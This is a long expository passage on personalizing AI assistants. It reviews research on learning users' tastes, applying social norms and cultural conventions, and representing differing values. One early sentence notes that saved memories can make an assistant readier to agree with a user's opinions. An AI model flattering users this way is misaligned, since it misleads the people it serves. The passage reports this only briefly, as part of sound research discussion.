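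Real systems also misread people. A misread user in the larger group rates the response 5 instead of 8, and one in the smaller group rates it 4 instead of 9. If the system misreads the same share e of each group, the average rating is 8.4 − 3.8e. With a quarter of users misread, it is 7.45, still well above 6.6. Matching keeps the average above 6.6 until e reaches 1.8/3.8, or about 47%, which is close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

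That wide margin depends on how evenly the users divide. If 95 users had the first set of ratings and only five had the second, short answers for everyone would average 7.8 and perfect matching would average 8.05. That quarter-point gain would disappear once the system misread about 8% of users, so where nearly everyone agrees, a fairly accurate system can do worse than a good default.

Fradkin and colleagues found a modest benefit in their simulation, which suggests that some real gains are small. Ratings also measure only how much people like something. A student may enjoy diagrams more than text without learning more from them.

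### Three ways to learn a taste

The cheapest method is to put the user's own instructions or saved memories into the text that the model reads before it answers. This works at once, with no further training. (A memory can also hold the user's opinions and make the assistant readier to agree with them, which is a separate problem from taste.)

Developers can also build the user into the reward model. The score r(x, y) then becomes r(x, y, u), where u is the user, so the same answer can score high for Ana and low for her friend. The simplest version trains a separate model on each person's choices, which needs a lot of choices from each person. Other versions share what they learn across users. In one of them, each user has a short list of numbers that stands for their tastes, and training minimizes

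α × (error in predicting this user's choices) + (1 − α) × (error in predicting choices with no user identified)

where α sets how much weight the individual gets.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three collections of preferences.

| Collection | Whose preferences | Share of items with any disagreement | How often the majority's choice matched a given user's |
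|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated users with opposite tastes by design | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models standing in for users | 87% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | Five human raters of summaries | 49% | 81–87% |

The researchers expected personalization to help most where users disagree with one another but are consistent with themselves, and the results supported this. The improvement was largest on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, the only dataset collected from people, most methods did about equally well, and personalizing added little. The researchers doubt that people agree with their own earlier choices much more than 90% of the time, so personalizing can add little there to a model that already predicts the majority's choice. But the five raters were hired to judge summaries of Reddit posts, a task in which accuracy matters a lot, so their agreement is weak evidence of how far people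 agree on tone or humour.

The version that shares learning across users did best overall, beating separate models for each user by up to 6%. But when one simulated user disagreed with the majority on two-thirds of the items, a separate model served that user better. A method designed for new users came close to full accuracy on Personal-LLM with 30 to 300 of a user's choices, though even 30 comparisons is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with an email.

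The worst method, which retrieved a user's three most relevant past choices and added them to the prompt, did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues ran it on a small model from 2023 and attribute its poor performance to the model's size, so the result is weak evidence against the memory features that assistants use today.

Training on individual preferences from the two simulated collections also reduced performance on separate tests of reasoning and safety by up to 20%, while training on those from TL;DR hardly changed these scores. Someone who likes short answers hasn't asked for worse reasoning, so a developer who trains a model on a user's choices has to check what else has changed.

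The remaining method is to ask users about their tastes, since few volunteer them in any lasting form. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had set standing instructions or built their own version of a chatbot. They had to turn away 858 of 1,071 respondents, although all had experience with such systems. The 169 people whose answers they analysed wanted more than warmth or a friendlier tone, and some had told their assistant to push back against them. A system that learns from what pleases people in the moment can easily miss stated tastes like these.

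### From simulated users to real ones

Much of the research on personalization relies on invented users, because real ones are expensive and their conversations are private. In June 2026, *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tested how much this matters, using 550 real conversations. People checked a system's work at three stages: describing the user, deciding which facts about the user mattered to a new request, and writing the answer.

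Raters found problems in an extra 22% of the facts when the descriptions came from real conversations rather than simulated ones. Over half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations. For example, the system noted that a user was learning French after a single translation request. In other cases, it mistook details of a task for facts about the user, as when it recorded five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter.

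Models also considered too much of this information relevant. The human raters thought about 20% of the facts should affect a given answer, while the models chose 40–60%. Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a computer-themed holiday recommended to someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

For the last stage, the researchers supplied only facts that the raters had agreed were relevant. Even so, the raters judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than a generic answer. On average, personalized answers from the best models were only slightly better than generic ones, and some open models did worse when they personalized. Language models rated the same answers more favorably than people did. Several gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's interests,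 with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions made almost no difference to the human raters.

Some of these errors are fairly easy to fix. A small model trained on the raters' judgments could flag unsupported facts and send them back for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, this raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%. Training also made a small model better than much larger ones at choosing relevant facts. Training a model to judge the finished answers worked much less well.

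The raters were hired and had never met the users, so they were guessing at someone else's taste. Feedback from the users themselves may work better. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated people, then let it adapt to 34 real participants through their simple reactions to its suggestions. The participants preferred the adapted answers more often, and their satisfaction and trust grew over several sessions. The study was small and used staged scenarios, but its participants were judging an assistant that had adapted to them. Training on simulated users may therefore be a reasonable start, provided real users can correct the system.

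### What people want adapted

An assistant needs some idea of when users want it to guess their tastes. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans in 2025 whether a chatbot should tailor its answer to what it knew about them. Each participant answered this for 20 of 60 requests.

People most often wanted a tailored answer about what to make for dinner (66%) and least often wanted one for two requests for help with Python code (21% each). On average, they wanted tailoring for 48% of subjective questions and 34% of objective ones. This is roughly what one would expect if people think of personalization as a matter of taste. But 63% also wanted a tailored answer about how to describe their strengths and weaknesses in a job interview, for which the assistant needs to know the user's history rather than their likes.

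People found it hard to turn these wishes into rules. Asked to write instructions for a chatbot, 22% told it not to personalize work topics, while 9% wanted personalization only for work. Others wrote instructions too vague to follow, such as to personalize "where a unique response is required". *Personalization in Practice* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people most often wanted personalization for food (18%) and entertainment (11%).

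The researchers then asked another 800 people to put standard questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, with personalization switched on, and send back the answers. They concluded that the chatbots personalized more than people wanted on most topics. That conclusion is shaky because they counted any recommendation outside the five most common answers as personalized. A chatbot that varied its suggestions at random would also score high on that measure.

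The results for particular topics are more convincing. ChatGPT did not adapt to differences in taste when people asked it to recommend cuisines: 378 of 387 got both Italian and Mexican, while four got Ethiopian and one got Vietnamese. It also matched dating apps to people poorly. It recommended Grindr, which is used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, of whom only two said they were queer men.

Tests with invented users were again misleading. When the researchers told a model that the user was Black, it recommended the film *Black Panther* every time. Of the 400 people who used their own ChatGPT accounts, half of them Black, only one got that recommendation.

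Black participants worried more than White participants about stereotyped answers (6.4 out of 10 against 3.6) and generic answers (6.2 against 4.8). Women worried more than men about both, although the gap for generic answers was small. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind, because personalized answers may rest on assumptions about the user's group, while unpersonalized answers suit the people the designers had in mind. Black participants wanted answers tailored to their race for 17% of requests, compared with 11% for White participants, so race-blind answers for everyone would not give them what they asked for.

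An assistant can partly avoid guessing at users' backgrounds by adapting to the tastes they have shown. Someone who has asked for three Ethiopian recipes probably likes Ethiopian food, whatever their race. This doesn't help with a new user, who has asked for nothing yet, or when group membership matters to the request, as when advice about a haircut depends on hair texture. In those cases the user can supply the detail, and the assistant should use it only for that purpose. Gemini also gave men and women different credit card recommendations, and no difference in taste would justify that.

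Users can correct a system's profile of them only if they know it exists. In the same study, 68% of the ChatGPT users had never heard of its saved memories. After looking at theirs, 91% said they would keep using the feature, but by the end of the study, after seeing more personalized answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. A user's initial willingness to use memory is therefore weak evidence that they like what it does.

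### When an agent does the choosing

The gain formula scores one choice at a time, so it doesn't account for the variety many people like across a series of choices. Suppose someone eats Italian food on 60% of their evenings out and something else on the rest. An agent that books the most likely cuisine every time will be right more often than with any other single guess, but the user will get only Italian food and lose the variety they had.

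In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) looked for this narrowing in the Facebook pages that 1,000 Americans had followed. They repeatedly gave GPT-4o two pages from one person's list and asked it to choose between them. A generic agent got no information about the person, while a personalized agent got their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

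Both agents leaned towards popular pages, which made people's choices less distinctive (more like everyone else's). This is one form of homogenization, the narrowing of differences between people who use the same AI. The generic agent reduced distinctiveness by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalized agent by only 0.08. But the personalized agent narrowed each person's own range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. These effects are small, but an agent that makes every choice would repeat them every day.

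In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents chose from the same catalogues on their behalf. The generic agent again favored popular titles, this time by a very wide margin (2.2 standard deviations). The personalized agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own, the opposite of the Facebook result. The personalized agent still narrowed the range of personalities that each person's choices typically appealed to, though not the range of genres. Personalizing may therefore preserve differences between people while reducing the variety each person encounters.

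Most of the personalized agents also failed to track who had unusual tastes. People who chose obscure films were no more likely than others to get obscure films from their agent, unless the agent had seen their actual choices in the same field. But seeing those choices made the narrowing worse, as did choosing one item at a time instead of the whole set together. Matz and colleagues suggest letting users set how much they want to explore. The studies measured the spread of people's choices but not their enjoyment, so some people may have been quite happy with a narrower selection. A request to be surprised also expresses a taste, and the agent can satisfy it only by sometimes passing over the most likely option.

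### Tastes that end up in other people's letters

A stored preference can become more than a taste when the assistant writes to a third person. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models account for this. It gave ten models the profiles of ten fictional users, each with about 150 facts, including five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then had to write 39 kinds of formal message, for instance to a tax official or a bank. Human annotators had decided in advance which preferences suited each message, since bold type might help a tax official but a joke would not.

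A good assistant would apply nearly all the suitable preferences and almost none of the unsuitable ones.

| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable ones applied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro applied preferences almost regardless of the reader. One model opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!", and another message, to an insurance agent, was signed "Rambo". The ten models applied between 38% and 86% of the unsuitable preferences. The lowest figure came from a small model that also ignored half of the suitable preferences, so it was less responsive to preferences in general. Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so forgetting does not explain the errors.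 When the researchers switched on step-by-step reasoning in two models, both applied more of the suitable preferences and more of the unsuitable ones.

Telling a model to apply preferences only where they fitted the task helped a great deal (see the last column) and reduced suitable use by at most four percentage points. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may need this instruction less. Even with the instruction, the best model still put an unwanted joke, emoji or nickname into a formal letter about one in eight times that it could have. The annotators also kept only clear cases, such as a bank disliking "Financial Wizard", and removed any on which people from different cultures might disagree. That excludes cases like Ben's first-name greeting to Seoul.

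## Social norms: when one shared rule serves people better

Someone who signs an email "Rambo" may find it funny, but the insurance agent who receives it may not. Messages, shared documents and meetings involve several people, who often do better if they all follow one rule, even when some would have chosen another. Philosophers and game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when this is true, which helps an assistant decide when to set a user's taste aside.

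### Lewis on conventions

Suppose two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. They like both equally, but each has to guess where the other will go. David Lewis called this a coordination problem, because everyone gains if they fit their actions together and there is more than one way to do it. If the friends happen to meet at Luigi's a few times, each will expect to find the other there and so have a reason to go back. They will then have a convention without ever having agreed on one.

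The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition from 1969. A regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that nearly everyone does;
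5. everyone would prefer a different, incompatible rule if nearly everyone followed that one instead.

Everyone must also know that these conditions hold, know that the others know it, and so on. The fourth condition keeps a convention going, since nobody wants to be the exception. The fifth makes it arbitrary, like the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), this is arguably still the standard view in philosophy. The paper adds that one person can have a convention with their past and future selves. Someone may put the date first in every file name so that she can find things next year. An assistant that tidied her file names would break a rule she relies on, even if the rule looked like a mere preference.

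Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, objects that some conventions survive even though few people follow them. Her example is a social circle where people are supposed to send a thank-you note after a dinner party, but hardly anyone does. By Lewis's definition, this is no longer a convention. The example is also a problem for an assistant that has learned only how often people send notes, because it would tell a guest not to bother, and the host might still be hurt.

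### Bicchieri on social norms

Expectations about what people *should* do are central to Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms. *Norms in the Wild*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of one of her books, explains that she treats norms as rules people prefer to follow only under certain conditions. People prefer to follow a social norm only if they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Fashions require only the empirical expectation. A person who would follow a rule whatever others did or thought holds something more like the moral convictions that Turiel and Skitka tried to measure.

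Bicchieri also thinks that social norms deal with a harder problem than Lewis's. The friends in his example both want to meet and only need to know where. Social norms apply where each person would gain by letting the others make the effort.

### An illustration with two colleagues

Mira and Tom write weekly notes for a joint project. Mira likes tables and Tom likes prose. Suppose each gains 1 from using their favourite format and 3 from using the same format as the other, because matching notes are easy to combine.

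| | Tom writes tables | Tom writes prose |
|---|---|---|
| Mira writes tables | Mira 4, Tom 3 (total 7) | Mira 1, Tom 1 (total 2) |
| Mira writes prose | Mira 0, Tom 0 (total 0) | Mira 3, Tom 4 (total 7) |

If each person's assistant caters perfectly to their taste, they end up in the top right cell with a total of 2, whereas either shared format would give them 7. Each assistant has understood its user correctly but hasn't taken the other person into account.

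Let m be what each person gains from matching. A shared format yields 1 + 2m in total, because only one of them gets their favourite, while separate favourites yield 2. Sharing is therefore better when 1 + 2m is greater than 2, or when m is greater than 0.5. Below that, each should write as they please.

The total doesn't show who gives up their favourite format. If m is above 1, even that person gains, and the two only need to agree on a format. They could toss a coin, which would give each an average of 3.5 when m is 3. If m is between 0.5 and 1, the person who gives up their favourite loses. With m at 0.8 and tables as the rule, Mira gets 1.8 and Tom gets 0.8, less than the 1 he could have had by writing prose.

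Taking turns would give each of them 1.3 on average, which is better than 1. But whenever it is Tom's turn to write tables, he does better that week by writing prose, and Mira faces the same temptation when it is her turn. Bicchieri's norms address this kind of problem. Tom will take his turn if he expects Mira to take hers and believes she thinks he should. An assistant that helped him skip his turn would please him this week but might end the arrangement for both of them.

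An assistant can also make it less useful for people to match each other. If it turns Tom's prose into a table whenever Mira opens it, both can keep the format they prefer. It can also convert dates, currencies and units of measurement, so people may need fewer shared formats than they used to. Conversion doesn't work for Ben's greeting, because his colleague in Seoul will care about what Ben chose to write.

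### Whose norm applies

Several sets of norms could apply to Ben's message. His office may use first names, Seoul offices commonly use titles, their profession may have its own habits, and the colleague may not share any of these. The coordination example suggests starting with the people whose behavior has to match, which in a private message means the reader. Ben's office norms matter when he writes to people in his office.

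A profession's norms matter most when strangers will rely on the document. A nurse can use everyday words at the bedside if a patient prefers them, but the next nurse needs the standard drug names in the chart. The patient can't waive that rule as they could a courtesy meant for their own benefit, because the rule protects the next nurse from a mistake.

Local customs are a fallback for when the writer knows nothing else about the reader. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, similarly distinguish between strangers and people who know each other. One person can't change what is appropriate among strangers, but friends can change it between themselves, for example by getting into the habit of taking turns to pay for dinner. Ben's past emails with his colleague should therefore count for more than a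 general fact about Korea.

### The theory of appropriateness

Joel Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that people usually follow norms by weighing what they would gain, as Mira and Tom would have to. In their theory, people act by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. Someone at a funeral does what a person like them does at an event like that, usually without thinking.

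In this theory, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys approval or disapproval, from a prison sentence to a frown. A norm is behaviour that a society's customary sanctions encourage, even among strangers. Some norms are explicit, such as laws, while others are implicit, such as how close to stand in conversation. People who enforce implicit norms may be unable to state them.

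This accounts for the thank-you notes, since disapproval alone can sustain a rule. It also avoids a weakness of the game theory. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that small changes in the assumed gains can change the result completely. Mira and Tom should share a format if matching is worth 0.6 to each of them but not if it is worth 0.4, and nobody could measure the difference. The game theory still shows when a shared rule leaves people better off, which the newer theory doesn't attempt.

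The 2024 paper concludes that no single standard of AI behaviour can suit every setting. Swearing may be fine in a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable in one for a kindergarten. A model that must be acceptable everywhere ends up talking like a corporate customer service representative. The sequel, *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), compares society to a patchwork quilt whose patches never come to match. It recommends giving AI systems much more information about their setting and letting them keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. Communities would adapt their own systems within wider social limits, and users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority. The company that supplies the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits.

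The main objection is that this leaves no ground for criticizing a bad norm. If acting well means acting as one's community approves, an assistant in a slave-owning society should help return people who escape. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the section of their 2024 paper on "pathological appropriateness", where they write that what is appropriate often isn't morally good and give slavery as an example. They also note that appropriateness can work against society as a whole, for instance when it keeps people from discussing politics and so from discovering how unpopular their government is.

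In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues respond to the charge of relativism. They argue that although norms differ, people can still study which ways of handling disagreement work and which lead to destructive conflict. In their view, societies defend the principle of condemning war crimes because it protects coexistence, and the principle doesn't need a timeless moral truth behind it. They call this "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism".

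The reply is a good argument against norms that set groups against each other. It is much weaker against an unjust norm that keeps the peace, since a caste system can be stable for centuries. The 2024 paper has a broader standard, "collective flourishing", which includes cooperation and the ability to adapt, and a critic could use it to condemn caste. But communities disagree about what flourishing is, and the theory offers no way to settle the disagreement.

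Asking the people concerned doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the discussion under the forum version of *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo argues that conventions, norms and institutions cause people's personal values. If so, people may approve of an unjust norm because they grew up under it, so their approval is weaker evidence that the norm is fair.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that people can't easily tell which of their rules are merely local, because breaking any of them feels wrong. They treat Turiel's theory as already refuted, which goes too far, because children in many of his experiments did distinguish rules about hitting from rules about pyjamas. But on both views, adults who have never seen a rule questioned may not realise it is local, and an assistant can help them by telling them that others do it differently.

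### Norm against preference: the PACT study

In June 2026, Borah and colleagues published PACT (Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off), a test of what models do when a norm and a preference conflict. Each scenario has an actor, who must decide what to do, and a receiver, whose country's norm applies. At a meal in India, for example, the norm is to wait for the host, but the actor would rather start while the food is hot. The model has to choose either the norm or the preference.

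The researchers took the norms from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference against each. They then varied who wanted what:

- the actor wants the personal option and the receiver wants the norm;
- the actor wants to follow the norm and the receiver wants the personal option;
- both want the personal option, and only the local custom stands against it.

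They also varied the age and gender of both people, and whether the actor came from the same country as the receiver, a nearby one or a distant one. The table orders the six models from most norm-following to most preference-allowing. Its last column comes from a later comparison in which the models answered the same survey questions as human participants.

| Model | In the main test | Compared with people |
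|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Almost always followed the norm | Close to people |
| Qwen 3 4B | Mostly followed the norm | Followed the norm more often |
| DeepSeek 7B | Mostly followed the norm | Close to people |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mixed | Allowed the preference much more often |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Often allowed the preference | Followed the norm more often |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allowed the preference most often | Followed the norm more often |

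Most models were more likely to set the norm aside when both people wanted the personal option. That is sensible, because a courtesy has little point if its recipient would rather do without it. Mistral applied the norm even then. Training the base models into assistants made Llama and Qwen more permissive and the other open models less so, which suggests that developers affect this balance whether or not they mean to.

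The models were most likely to make exceptions for preferences about taste, style or identity, less likely for those about health, diet or safety and about directness in communication, and least likely for those about habit, comfort or convenience. Ranking convenience low makes sense, but an assistant should surely excuse someone from a dish because of an allergy before it excuses someone who dislikes the flavour.

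Country affected the models' choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. Their answers allowed more personal choice in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and held people to the norm more in most of Asia and the Middle East. They were also stricter with locals than with foreigners. An assistant with these tendencies would be stricter about titles with a Korean employee than with Ben, and might fail to account for a Korean office that no longer uses them.

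The researchers then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 scenarios, and collected 4,098 judgments. Participants said what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans allowed themselves slightly less. The country where a scenario took place predicted the answers best. People agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, perhaps because they knew how much the custom varied there. Asking locals is therefore a good way to learn about a norm, but a single local's answer can be misleading.

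GPT-5.4-mini was the best of the six models at picking the option that most people chose. To test whether the models could also identify which scenarios divided people, the researchers prompted them to answer as people of various countries, ages and genders, then checked whether each model's answers varied most where the human answers did. The best correlation, again for GPT-5.4-mini, was only 0.24. A model like this can predict the usual answer without identifying when it is controversial, so it may present a norm to a user as settled when locals disagree about it.

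The models in PACT are small, and today's leading assistants may do better, though larger models showed the same broad pattern. The forced choice also leaves out what a tactful person would often do, such as asking the host. The ranking did not hold for the survey questions, where Llama was stricter than people and Mistral was close to them. The question's wording evidently matters a great deal, so the ranking is weak evidence of how a given model would advise Ben.

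### When a shared style serves nobody

An assistant can also standardize people's writing without being asked. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

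The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means that a language model represents them identically. Both shifts were small, but the Indians moved further towards the Americans' natural style (0.22 standard deviations) than the Americans moved towards the Indians' (0.12).

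A second test gave a similar result. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for unaided writing and 83.5% for writing with suggestions. For the leave emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on the emails written with suggestions, so little trace of the writer's country remained. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by about the same amount for writers in both countries.

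Indians who wrote about Diwali unaided described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions from GPT-4o tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings instead. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 unaided Indians chose sushi as a favourite food, but three of the 36 with suggestions did. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

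Suggestions helped the Indian writers finish 35% faster (the Americans finished 30% faster), but the Indian writers gained nothing from the more American style itself. There is almost no value in making an essay about Diwali match an American one. A leave email goes to the writer's own boss, who in most cases probably expects an Indian style. The American style would have made more sense in a message to an American client. The study didn't measure how readers reacted, so it can't show how much harm the change did.

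Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to one model or to short suggestions. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) also reports a shift in complete drafts. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains* (2026) points out that rewriting systems often treat non-standard varieties of English as faults to correct. Giving the assistant more context is a partial remedy. In a trial before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-4o made Indian suggestions once the text mentioned something Indian. But a writer shouldn't have to mention Diwali to get help that suits an Indian office, and a setting for specifying the intended reader would be simpler.

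### Norms to explain and norms to enforce

An assistant explains a norm when it tells the user what people expect and what may happen if the user does something else, and then writes what the user decides on. It enforces a norm when it follows the rule no matter what the user wants. OpenAI now makes following social norms a default, which falls between explaining and enforcing.

Enforcing a shared rule makes sense when many people rely on it, one exception can cause trouble for the rest, and another rule would have worked just as well. For example, a doctor who prefers to put the month first can see dates that way on screen, but the hospital's stored records should use one format for everyone.

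Lewis's conditions help to identify norms that don't deserve this protection. In a true convention, people have roughly the same preferences and would be about as happy with another rule. A norm that always burdens the same group doesn't meet those conditions. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Babcock and others, which found that women get more of the unrewarding tasks at work. Women volunteer for these tasks more often than men do, are asked to do them more often, and say yes more often. If a woman wants help refusing to organize the office party for the fourth year running, an assistant should draft the refusal, not enforce the norm by drafting an acceptance. It should perhaps also mention that her colleagues would find it hard to reject a suggestion to take turns.

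An assistant should also explain a norm if the people it applies to disagree about it, or follow it only because they think everyone else supports it. According to Bicchieri, norms of the second kind can collapse once people learn what others really think. An assistant that quietly corrected every departure from such a norm would hide the evidence people need to find this out. An assistant with many millions of users could keep an unpopular norm in place this way.

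PACT includes a harder case, in which an American woman is about to go out with the Afghan family she is visiting and would rather wear a loose scarf than a hijab that covers her hair. The study treats this as the same kind of choice as how much to tip in an American restaurant. But many people, including many Afghans, consider the hijab rule unjust, and breaking it may put her or her hosts in danger. The assistant should tell her about the danger and suggest that she ask the family, who know the local risks far better than it does. It can do that without calling the rule right, and the decision is still hers.

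Ben's case is much milder. Nobody in his office or in Seoul depends on every email opening the same way, so the assistant has no reason to enforce a rule. But Ben may not know how his greeting will come across, which is a reason to speak up. If the colleague has signed earlier emails with a first name, the assistant can write the greeting Ben wants. Otherwise it should draft the message with the family name and title, and explain why in a sentence. If Ben still prefers the first name, the assistant should use it, because he knows the colleague and will have to repair any offence himself. The way the colleague signs the reply will be better evidence for how to open the next email than the assistant's knowledge of Korea.

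## Values: reflect one user's, show several, or seek common terms

Ana can accept that her friend likes long letters, and Ben can accept that offices in Seoul use titles. But Chidi thinks a manager who hides the truth to spare someone's feelings is making a mistake, and the manager may think the same about him. An assistant that treats candour as Chidi's taste misses his claim that other people ought to be candid too. If it treats candour as a convention, it will look for a rule that suits both sides about equally well, but here one side would have to act against its own standards.

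Unlike in Eli's case, the assistant also can't look up who is right. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that genuine goods, such as liberty and equality, conflict, so people have to give up some of one to get more of the other. John Rawls argued that people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing, because they have had different experiences and weigh the same evidence differently. Some answers can still be better than others, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't assume that careful thought would lead them all to its own view.

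### Schwartz's value theory

An assistant needs a way to describe a user's values before it can reflect them. Researchers usually use the theory of Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as stable aims that guide people across many situations. He argues that nearly everyone holds the same basic values but ranks them differently, and that no value is good or bad in itself.

The current version has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change (independent thought, new experiences) is opposite conservation (security, tradition, conformity), and self-enhancement (achievement, power) is opposite self-transcendence (care for others, tolerance). An answer that strongly favours security will therefore usually give less weight to novelty, and no answer can favour all 19 values.

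Schwartz measures these values with 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. Researchers average the three ratings for each value and subtract the respondent's average across all 57. Someone who averages 5 on security and 4 overall scores +1 on security, while someone who rates everything 5 scores 0 on every value.

Candour is not listed as a separate value. The nearest values are dependability (being someone others can trust) and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people). Chidi would probably score high on dependability and low on conformity, but someone who simply enjoys provoking colleagues would also score low on conformity. The questionnaire also has no question about whether everyone else should share the respondent's ranking, so it can't show which values a person holds as moral convictions.

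### Three forms of pluralism

In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues published a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI for people whose values and preferences differ. They distinguished three ways a model might respond when people disagree. Suppose someone asks, "Should I tell a colleague in writing that their delay let the team down?" The shares in the last row are invented.

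| Form | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the range of reasonable answers | Some people think colleagues are owed the plain truth, others would say it only in person, and others would leave it to the manager |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen viewpoint | For someone who puts candour first, yes, and the message should say what the delay cost |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | It says "yes, plainly" in 50% of conversations, "yes, but gently" in 30% and "no" in 20% |

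(The first form takes its name from the Overton window, the range of views that the public treats as acceptable.)

Showing a range of answers helps a user who is still deciding, though someone has to judge which answers are reasonable. If the user has already decided and wants a draft, steering is more helpful. The distributional form is useful for predicting a survey but odd for giving advice, since each user would get an answer drawn at random.

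In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep the three forms but also ask whose preferences count. A developer might aim to match a whole population, a country or a subgroup, and success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. They imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two figures would be badly wrong about both groups but would still correctly predict that half of all people prefer A.

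They also ask for different evidence for each form. For the Overton form they propose two measures:

coverage = (supported views that the model gives) / (all views that people support)

validity = (supported views that the model gives) / (all views that the model gives)

If people hold four views and the model lists five, including three of those four, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, but its validity falls if nobody holds the added ones. For steering, telling the model about a group has to move its answer closer to what members of that group say, not just change it. The answer should stay the same on questions where groups agree.

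Wu and Bodhwani leave personalization for one user outside the scheme. In their view, a system that can predict what Chidi wants may not represent disagreement among many people, and representing that disagreement doesn't ensure a suitable answer for Chidi. Only four of the 29 studies that met their criteria tested the Overton form, and none of those four looked at the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. Researchers have therefore studied how to imitate groups much more than how to present a dispute fairly.

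### The case for personal values

Gârbacea argues, mainly on grounds of autonomy and fairness, that an assistant should reflect each user's own values. She says people should be able to define those values themselves instead of getting the values of the people who rated the model's answers. She cites earlier research in which models' opinions matched those of liberal, educated and Western people better than those of other groups. Users outside those groups have the most to gain from an assistant that starts from their own values.

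Pooling may also draw people towards the middle. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question rose by nearly 70% with extensive use of language models. Some of those writers may have become more thoughtful, but if a writer had a view and the essay left it out, an assistant working from their values might have preserved it.

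Her evidence that personalization improves answers supports adapting to a user's style but is less relevant to values. She reports gains of 15–30% on the LaMP benchmark, whose tasks include writing headlines and email subject lines in a person's usual style.

Gârbacea accepts that an assistant could make people's present values so comfortable that they never reconsider them. She would have developers satisfy users' preferences as long as users still encounter other views, and points out that many people want to encounter them. This limit is sensible, but it gives up part of the original claim, because an assistant that must show Chidi other views is no longer working from his values alone.

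### Steering answers with a value profile

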